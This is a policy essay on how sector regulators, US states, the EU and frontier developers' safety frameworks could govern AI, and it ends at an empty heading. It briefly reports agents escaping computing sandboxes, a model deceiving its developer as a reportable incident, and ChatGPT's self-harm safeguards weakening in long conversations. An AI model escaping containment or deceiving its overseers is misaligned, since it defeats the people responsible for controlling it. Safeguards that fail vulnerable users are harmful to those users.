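### A safety plan for every deployer

A sector regulator still has to choose what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Crum think performance standards can work for a narrow task, but deployers rarely keep the task narrow. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, which seems harmless, and then let it answer questions about allergens. Liability adapts to any use, but a court can act only after someone has been hurt. Coglianese and Crum therefore favour management-based regulation, the approach behind HACCP in food safety. They write mainly about developers, but a sector regulator could regulate deployers the same way.

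If a hospital wanted a model to draft discharge letters, its staff would list the ways a letter could hurt someone, such as by giving the wrong dose or omitting an allergy. They would decide who checks each letter before it goes out, compare a sample with patients' records every month, and change the procedure when they found errors. The health regulator would audit this work and compare error rates between hospitals. It could do this without knowing how the model works, as long as it could tell whether the letters were right.

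One difficulty is that the model can change. A meat plant that buys a new oven knows it must recheck its safety plan, but a hospital's supplier may update the model without telling anyone. Last month's error rates then describe a model the hospital no longer uses. The hospital can ask for notice in its contract, but a large developer may refuse. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks.

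Courts may be slow to settle whether a model's developer or its deployer is liable for a harm. American product law generally holds a component's supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the final product. Wang and colleagues explain that this rule assumes the component can still be distinguished from the product. Once a deployer has retrained a model on its own data, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's, so a court has to reconstruct who changed what. A regulator that puts every duty on the deployer avoids this dispute, but may then punish a firm for a fault it could neither see nor repair.

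### Shared tools for separate agencies

Few sector regulators employ many people who understand AI. Mulligan and Bamberger think governments should lend these agencies expertise and let them keep their authority. Their main example is the Biden administration, in which Mulligan served as a senior technology official in 2023 and 2024.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The framework gave organisations a common way to find, measure and reduce risks, but left the acceptable level of risk up to each organisation and the laws of its field. By July 2024, the government had also hired more than 200 AI and technology specialists and placed many of them in agencies that lacked such staff.

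The health department then wrote a rule for its own sector under the Affordable Care Act, which already banned discrimination in healthcare based on race, sex, age and other characteristics. The 2024 rule required healthcare providers and insurers to take "reasonable steps" to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision-making tools, including AI. If they did not, the department could order them to correct it. The duty fell on the hospital or insurer that used the tool, regardless of who built it.

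Mulligan and Bamberger prefer this arrangement to a single AI regulator. They argue that aviation needed a new agency because aeroplanes created a new industry, whereas AI enters industries that already have regulators. A few very rich companies with similar interests would also find it easier to capture one specialised agency than many. And firms could appeal to the new agency's general rules to escape stricter ones in medicine or finance.

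These are good reasons to keep sector regulators, but weaker reasons not to add a regulator for developers. Sector agencies can also be captured, as happened in offshore drilling.

The American example also shows more about design than results. Mulligan and Bamberger describe what the agencies were told to do and what help they received, but do not measure whether patients suffered less discrimination. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the programme. The centre mostly used the shared tools to pass methods to the agencies. To learn from the agencies, a centre would also need comparable results from them.

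### Britain's incomplete centre

Britain chose a similar design in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The principles served as framework goals, but regulators had no legal duty to follow them. The government said it might add such a duty later.

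The white paper also promised central functions. Officials would monitor whether the approach was working, assess risks across the economy, watch for new ones, and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would also help firms test new products and educate the public. These functions were close to those of an experimentalist centre.

The government set up a central team in its technology department. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise, a small sum for the regulators of an entire economy. It also asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Four of them, covering data protection, competition, communications and finance, started a joint advice service for firms whose products fell under more than one of their remits. The AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute,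 began testing advanced models.

Parliament's early reviews supported the design but doubted that it had enough money and power. A House of Lords inquiry wanted the central support teams to get funding faster and some regulators to have powers to investigate and punish, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that the sectoral approach was right. But it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers turned out to have gaps, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

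Later reviews were harsher. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still urging the government to give the principles legal force, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinated them, although the white paper had promised central functions more than three years earlier. The committee called for an AI law and a new regulator.

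In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The government had no legal power to examine a model or halt its deployment, and incident reporting was not compulsory. The AI Security Institute had world-class expertise, but it was not a regulator and relied on developers' cooperation. If it disagreed with a developer about whether a model was safe, it could not make the developer act.

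Britain therefore built only the first part of the experimentalist cycle. Regulators received common goals and published plans for meeting them, but they had no duty to report results in a comparable form or defend them to other regulators, and a regulator that did little faced no penalty. The British experience is poor evidence of how well a complete cycle would work, but it shows how easily a government can leave central coordination unfinished, because regulators carry on with their ordinary work and nobody is clearly responsible for the risks that no single regulator covers.

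Ministers have sent mixed signals about changing this. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said the existing framework might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the government proposed adding powers to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). By December it wanted an international agreement before any dedicated British law, and planned to seek one through its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

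The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight that month and rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law.

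Reynolds worries about the penalty default. American and Chinese companies make most of the best models, and the harshest penalty Britain can impose on a foreign developer is to keep its model out of the country, which would also hurt British users. A developer that threatened to leave might be bluffing, since rivals could take its customers. But a sector regulator is in an even weaker position than the government, because it can only threaten to exclude the model from one part of the economy.

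### How authorities responded to chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the system neither ended the conversations nor alerted his parents. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides.

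On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A school or clinic could not have fixed this weakness in the model and would have struggled to notice it. OpenAI had the conversations, and bereaved families found some of them on their children's devices. The lawsuits did more than any regulator's monitoring to bring the problem to public attention.

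The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has an unusually wide remit. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were for a study and did not require any company to change its product. The FTC can also sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, and a settlement can require the company to make changes.

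The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows far more about testing treatments, but its power over software depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. An app that its maker presents as a treatment for depression can count as a medical device, but a general assistant usually does not, even if many people talk to it about their depression. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

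The argument for regulating uses works best when a deployer chooses a use and can answer for it, as a hospital does with discharge letters. It is weaker when users choose the use themselves. Users made ChatGPT a counselling service by turning to it for counselling, without OpenAI having to decide to offer one. No health regulator had approved the service or had clear authority to inspect it.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy and put the department that licenses therapists in charge of enforcement. The ban covers products sold as therapy but may not cover a general assistant that people use for therapy. A California law in force since January 2026 applies more broadly to companion chatbots. Each operator must publish and follow a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators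 must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services. The law comes close to management-based regulation for deployers and gives a health office reports it can compare across operators.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more direct influence over OpenAI, because the company wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. They wrote to OpenAI about the deaths in September 2025. The conditions they obtained in October confirmed that a safety committee of the board could require safeguards and halt the release of a model. Their influence came from laws on charities and companies and from the timing of the restructuring, so they could not have used it in the same way against a competitor that was not restructuring.

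OpenAI changed ChatGPT without being ordered to by a regulator. It introduced parental controls in September and an updated model in October, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that the new model's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's standards 65 per cent less often. The lawsuits and public pressure probably hastened these changes, but the company set the standard and measured the improvement itself.

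In Britain the obvious regulator was Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what the chatbot produces. A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither could fall outside the Act, even if the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom can fine a service up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, so it can put heavy pressure on a company that both runs a chatbot and trains the model.

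OpenAI both builds the model and runs the app, which made its case easier than many others will be. If a small company built a companion app on somebody else's model, Ofcom or a state could make the company add filters or close the app, but the company could not retrain the model. An earlier American lawsuit, over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, tested whether companies further up the supply chain could be held responsible. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims to proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

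### Which cross-domain risks can sector regulators handle?

This design should handle harm spread thinly across sectors better than the other four kinds of cross-domain risk, provided that every regulator sends the central team comparable reports. The team would also need data from developers, as the ChatGPT case shows.

When the same flaw appears in many products, sector regulators can limit the damage by making deployers check the model's work, keep a second method available and report errors. A central team that saw the same error in hospitals and insurance companies could then report it to the developer. In Britain, the team could ask for a correction but would have no general power to require one.

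Sector regulators can still be useful against an AI capability that works on any target. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing each step towards a harm and strengthening controls on the steps that AI does not make easy. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so officials can screen orders and license the people who handle dangerous organisms. These measures work even if the attacker used an open model that no developer can recall. They will weaken if AI makes it possible to produce the weapon from materials that nobody controls.

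Regulators need to write rules together to deal with failures between agents. Bank and airline regulators could agree, for example, on how often a purchasing agent may retry a payment and which company must investigate when a booking goes wrong. This is practical for pairs of industries that already deal with each other, but much harder when the agents' owners have no regulator in common and nobody expected their agents to interact.

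This design cannot address dangers that arise before a model is released, and Britain's AI Security Institute can help with them only if the developer agrees.

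## Can states and countries serve as laboratories for AI rules?

A sector regulator's authority usually depends on a product in its own sector, but a legislature has no such limit. California or France can pass a law that applies to any company doing business there, whatever its product is for. States and countries could therefore be the local units, with a federal government, the European Union or an international body as the centre.

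The best-known statement of this idea comes from US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single courageous state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Cai and Treisman (2007) note in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that people have since used the remark in the Supreme Court to defend state control over matters ranging from medical marijuana to jury trials. Economists are less sure that states will run enough experiments, or the right ones.

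### When local rules make sense

*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) recommends giving each public service to the lowest level of government whose territory covers its benefits and costs. Local officials know more about what residents want, and national politicians find it hard to give one region more than another. But a town cannot end a recession with a tax cut, because residents will spend most of the money elsewhere. Oates offers these as guidelines rather than firm principles.

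A state that lets its schools use AI tutors will see most of the benefits and mistakes itself. If the same state makes a developer remove a model's ability to break into computer networks, hospitals in other states and countries gain as much as its own. Economists call these effects on outsiders spillovers. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) explains that a government that counts only its own residents' benefits will do too little of anything that also benefits outsiders. It describes a model by Besley and Coate in which local choice is better when spillovers are weak, because each community gets what suits it, and central choice is better when they are strong. By that test, states should write many of the rules on using AI, but a higher authority should write those on the most dangerous capabilities.

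States might also compete for AI companies by weakening their rules. Oates cites a handful of studies that looked for such a race to the bottom in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states. They found no fall in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. If anything, there were signs that states were trying to outdo one another in protecting the environment. This is only partly reassuring for AI. Voters have a reason to object to a factory because much of its pollution falls on their own state, but most of the people a frontier model might harm live outside the state that attracted its developer.

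### Why too few states would run the test

Free-riding is a more basic problem for Brandeis's laboratories. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) credits *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) with the first formal analysis of it. A politician who wants to be re-elected may be blamed for trying a policy that fails, but risks nothing by waiting for another state to test it.

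Suppose ten states are each considering a different version of a new AI rule. Testing a version costs a state $1.5 million, and each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. If any version works, all ten states adopt it and each gains $10 million.

A state acting alone expects to gain 2 from a test, which is more than the test costs. A second state's test raises the chance of at least one success from 20 to 36 per cent, which is worth 1.6 to that state, slightly more than the cost. A third test would raise the chance to 48.8 per cent, but the state running it would gain only 1.28, less than the cost, so it waits. Only two states therefore run tests, and there is a 64 per cent chance that neither finds a rule that works.

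| States testing | Chance of at least one success | What the last test is worth to the state running it | What it is worth to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.60 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.28 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.27 | 2.7 |

If all ten states ran tests, the chance of success would be 89 per cent. Even the tenth test would be worth 2.7 to the group, more than its cost of 1.5. After costs, the ten states together expect to gain 33 from two tests and 74 from ten.

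The two tests may also come late, because every state would rather wait while two others test. With two states testing, each tester expects a net gain of 2.1, while each of the eight that wait expects 3.6.

A central government can solve this with a matching grant, the standard remedy that Agrawal and colleagues describe. The grant covers a share of local spending, and the share rises with the spillover. In this example, the central government would have to cover about 1.25 of each test's cost of 1.5 before the tenth state was willing to join. It could also require trials, or make them a condition for other funding, as the Obama administration did with education grants. In each case, it should insist that states publish their results in a form others can use, because the example assumes that everybody recognises a success when it happens.

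The example also assumes that a rule that works in one state suits all the others. Predictions differ once states can choose what to test. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that free-riding can encourage variety, since a state learns more from a test that nobody else is running than from repeating its neighbour's. Callander and Harstad are more pessimistic. In their model, two districts want somewhat different policies, and one district's success helps the other only if the policy is close to what the other wants. Both would do best by testing compromises, but left alone, each picks a policy its neighbour will dislike, even one that suits itself less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own test instead of copying.

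Callander and Harstad's remedy is a "clumsy" central government that will later impose one district's policy on both. The districts compete to have their own policy chosen, in what they call a policy tournament, which gives them a reason to test policies and makes those policies more similar. However, the loser must live with a policy it likes less, and the argument rests on a mathematical model with no data from actual states. The tournament also requires the centre to wait until the states have tested something.

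### Three state laws from one template

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three laws share the "same core regulatory template". All three focus on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

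According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought New York's law closer to California's approach, applied it to fewer developers and reduced its penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
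| Safety framework and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The laws differ mainly on audits. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in all three states, but the final laws in the first two left it out, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

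SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by someone with no financial interest in the company. The auditor can read documents that the public sees only in redacted form. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and explains any important departures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

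The audit will show whether a company kept its promises but not whether keeping them made anyone safer. To judge safety, the states rely mostly on incident reports. From 2029, the Illinois emergency agency must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the Act that it recommends. California must start publishing similar totals in 2027, and New York's new office is due to report every year. Legislators will therefore have a regular occasion to revise the rules, as the experimentalist cycle requires.

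States and countries may have little evidence to learn from. Illinois counts an event as a critical safety incident mainly if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell below California's reporting threshold. A state could report no incidents because its rules worked or because it was lucky, and other developers cannot learn from anonymous totals whose practices to copy. None of the three laws requires a state to compare its results with another state's or defend them to other regulators.

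Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, complain that a "mythology" of state laboratories still dominates discussion of federalism. They would rather judge policy experiments by their rigour, including whether anyone controlled for other possible causes of the result. The three laws barely qualify as experiments by that standard.

The laws are similar, contrary to Callander and Harstad's prediction that districts without a strong centre will drift apart. This looks more like their tournament. California Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there is no federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois will let developers comply by following federal rules instead, if those rules are at least as strict and also require audits. Both states seem to have written their laws with a later national standard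 in mind.

The three states' laws may also be similar for simpler reasons. Copying a law takes less work than drafting one, and companies that operate everywhere lobby for uniform rules. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and the law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard". That standard may well protect people better than no law would, but legislators can learn little more from three nearly identical laws than from one.

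### The fight over federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws federal officials considered too burdensome. The order made trials more expensive for states, whereas the central government in the ten-state example pays states to run them.

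It is unclear how much the order can achieve. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and it has contested every federal attempt since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) treats Colorado's AI law as the test case in court. The law covered the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, where local rules make more sense than they do for frontier models.

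Congress can override state laws but has not agreed to do so. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the four leading American developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By early December, the three main bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' midterm gains to leave the patchwork of state laws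 in place, though they could also bring a federal standard.

Supporters of pre-emption have a good argument that the national government should set the rule for frontier models, since a safer model benefits everyone in the country, and that a company should not have to satisfy fifty versions of it. But the burden of complying with different state laws is modest while those on frontier models are nearly identical. The timing of pre-emption matters more. A three-year freeze that began in 2026 would have lasted until after Illinois's first audits were due, so Congress would have ended the experiment before seeing a result. A federal minimum that states can exceed avoids this, and Congress could still impose a single standard once some state had evidence for a better one.

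### Is Europe setting the world's rules?

Countries have the same reasons to free-ride as American states, and no government above them can pay for trials or choose a winner. The EU has hoped to lead through the size of its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers adopts the EU standard, and if selling two versions of its product costs too much, it applies that standard everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, spread in both ways. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and it influenced laws in California and Brazil.

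Ben Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the AI Act will repeat this success. He thinks experimentalist governance better describes the Act's influence abroad, with the EU as one of many regulators that watch one another and borrow what seems to work.

He argues that companies can easily sell different AI applications in different places, as they already do with many smartphone apps, whereas social networks are hard to split by country because their value lies in connecting everyone. An AI firm can therefore follow EU rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere.

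Apart from its bans and some duties to inform the public, the EU's AI Act sets few concrete rules. Companies have considerable freedom over their own practices if they document and justify them, and other bodies will write the technical standards later. The Act also contains two competing strategies. National authorities mostly supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum suggests that one strategy may eventually dominate, and he doubts that other countries will copy a law that leaves so much undecided.

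Crum is convincing about how much the Act leaves open, and less convincing about countries learning from one another. He describes experimentalist governance as having no central rule-setter, but somebody still has to collect comparable results, and no international body can demand them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement of shared aims.

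His point about the market also applies better to products than to models. A car maker can install a different assistant in its European cars, but a developer that has spent months training a model is unlikely to train another for each region. If the AI Office makes the developer fix a dangerous capability before release, Americans will probably get the corrected model too. The Brussels effect may therefore be stronger for general-purpose models than Crum expects.

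The EU has since changed the Act's timetable. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would apply from December 2027 for those uses and from August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. The dates for developers of general-purpose models did not change. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The EU has therefore postponed most of the work that national authorities would have done in parallel, so comparing them will also have to wait.

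The Commission's plan to revise the law offers little support for Crum's view, because the high-risk rules had not yet produced any results to learn from. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser defend such revision in principle. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, officials feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. But they also note that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan. The Commission pointed instead to technical standards that were not ready.

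### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product. It is unrelated to the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that OpenAI's agents escaped from. Suppose a company has built a tool that screens job applicants but isn't sure how discrimination law applies to it, and the regulator doesn't know how well the tool works. They agree on a plan, run the tool on past applications, compare its rejection rates for different groups, and correct it before any employer buys it.

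The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, though the 2026 revision gives them longer. A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith will not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm. National authorities must report each year on results and lessons, and can suggest changes to the Act. As written, these rules come closer to the full experimentalist cycle than anything in the American state laws.

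The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it, relative to companies that had not, which suggests that investors valued the regulator's attention. The finding does not show whether customers were safer, and because the regulator chose the participants, they may have been stronger companies to begin with.

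AI sandboxes have produced more guidance than outcome data so far. Spain chose twelve high-risk systems for an early pilot in 2025 and used the experience to write guides for other companies. Utah set up an AI office with a "learning lab" in 2024 and made mental health chatbots its first subject. The following year, the state legislature required these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricted advertising and the sale of users' data. Utah took only about a year to go from study to law, but it has yet to show that the law helped users.

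Sandboxes can also weaken regulation. If countries compete to attract AI companies, they can easily offer lenient sandboxes, and officials who work closely with a company for months may come to see its problems as their own. Sandboxes also suit single-purpose products much better than general-purpose models, because a trial of how a model screens job applicants in Madrid won't reveal how the same model could help someone attack a hospital.

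### Giving residents a share of the decision

Governments can serve as local units without giving ordinary residents any part in the experiment. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because it will affect everyone. Under co-governance, citizens hold some of the decision-making power, help set the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years, so an election or a single public consultation is not enough.

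The chapter's best example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, a city of 1.3 million people. More than 14,000 residents a year took part in neighbourhood and regional meetings to decide how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget and to check how the city had carried out the previous year's decisions. The chapter reports less corruption and less political use of public funds. In Kentucky, a federal programme employed a local survivor of a serious flood to connect her community with the disaster agency, and she worked to raise the limit on rebuilding grants.

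Local governments can ignore their residents as thoroughly as national ones, so local control is not the same as co-governance. The chapter argues that federalism alone is not enough for AI, because AI reaches across every border, whereas a school mainly affects its own town. It calls for involving citizens at the national level as well, partly to stop large AI companies from writing their own rules.

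Co-governance would answer some of the democratic criticism of experimentalism, particularly of private arrangements such as the nuclear industry's secret grades. It also fits the experimentalist view that the people a policy affects know where it fails. But while residents of Porto Alegre could see whether the city had paved their street, they could not judge in the same way whether a developer had properly tested a model for hacking skills. The chapter also does not specify exactly how an AI assembly would work. Co-governance looks most promising where AI affects residents directly, as in a school district's choice of tutoring software or a police force's use of face recognition. Illinois has made even these local experiments harder, because SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules.

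### One product everywhere

The more a rule's benefits spread to other states, the less a comparison between states can reveal about it. Suppose that in 2028 an Illinois audit leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw. The developer will almost certainly send the corrected model to all its customers, so people in neighbouring Indiana will be just as safe as people in Illinois. A researcher who compared the two states would find no difference and might conclude that the audit had achieved nothing.

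States and countries can still vary who gets access to a product. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people there began using tools that get around such blocks. A difference in access between countries can therefore yield evidence within days, but users can quickly erode that difference.

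Rules for deployers allow a more meaningful comparison between states, because companies would have to offer different services in each one. Illinois bans AI therapy, California makes operators of companion chatbots follow a protocol for suicidal users, and Utah allows mental health chatbots but restricts how companies run them. Researchers could track young people's use of these services and their emergency department visits in the three states. They would have to account for users who turn to a general assistant instead, and for the small number of serious cases in any one state.

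Developers are better units of comparison than states for laws on frontier models, because California, New York and Illinois will receive reports on mostly the same companies and models. The companies differ in what they test for, how they respond to warnings and when they decide to stop. Illinois's auditors will begin to describe some of these differences in 2028.

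## Can AI developers write their own safety rules under peer review?

In the third design, the local units are the few companies that train the most advanced models, because they can retrain a model, limit what it will do or decide not to release it. A hospital regulator can do none of these things, and a state can only order someone else to do them. Each company writes its own safety rules, reports how they worked and defends them to people who do similar work at other companies. A public body acts as the centre. It compares the results and raises the minimum standard for every company as better methods appear.

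If developers write their own safety rules under peer review, those rules can cover the model itself, even before release. But this approach also gives discretion to the firms with the most to gain from lenient rules.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published theirs by then.

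The method resembles a food plant's safety plan. A company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from the model to a disaster, such as a novice using it to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which the model would make that path much easier to follow. Staff test the model during training, before release and afterwards. They must try hard to draw out its full abilities, because a model can look safe when the testers have just used it badly.

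If the model comes close to a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some block dangerous requests, and others protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company is supposed to stop.

All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

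When OpenAI applied its safety framework to its Astra model, it both set the threshold and decided that the model had crossed it. *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that further tests had confirmed the company's suspicion that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation, OpenAI's first at this level, meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

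Companies can loosen their own frameworks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

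Experimentalists expect rules to change, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for its change. But no regulator or rival had to uphold it, whereas the bakery that stopped washing its production line had to persuade reviewers that the new method was better.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU has gone furthest in connecting these frameworks to a public centre, through the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from autumn 2024, and thirteen independent experts led it. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. Some campaigners complained that large developers had separate workshops with those leading the drafting.

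The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a framework covering at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, as METR notes, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, so there is always a further threshold to watch for.

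A signatory must judge the risks acceptable before it proceeds, send the AI Office a report on each model, and reassess its framework at least once a year. It must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

This is close to the experimentalist cycle. The Act also requires the AI Office to encourage revision of the code itself, particularly as technical standards emerge. But peer review is missing, because no signatory has to defend its framework to another.

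About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information. This extra work is a mild penalty default for not signing.

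Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to tell how firmly it will use these powers, or whether it will challenge a developer's framework that contains every required element but sets the wrong thresholds.

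### Two rivals test each other's models

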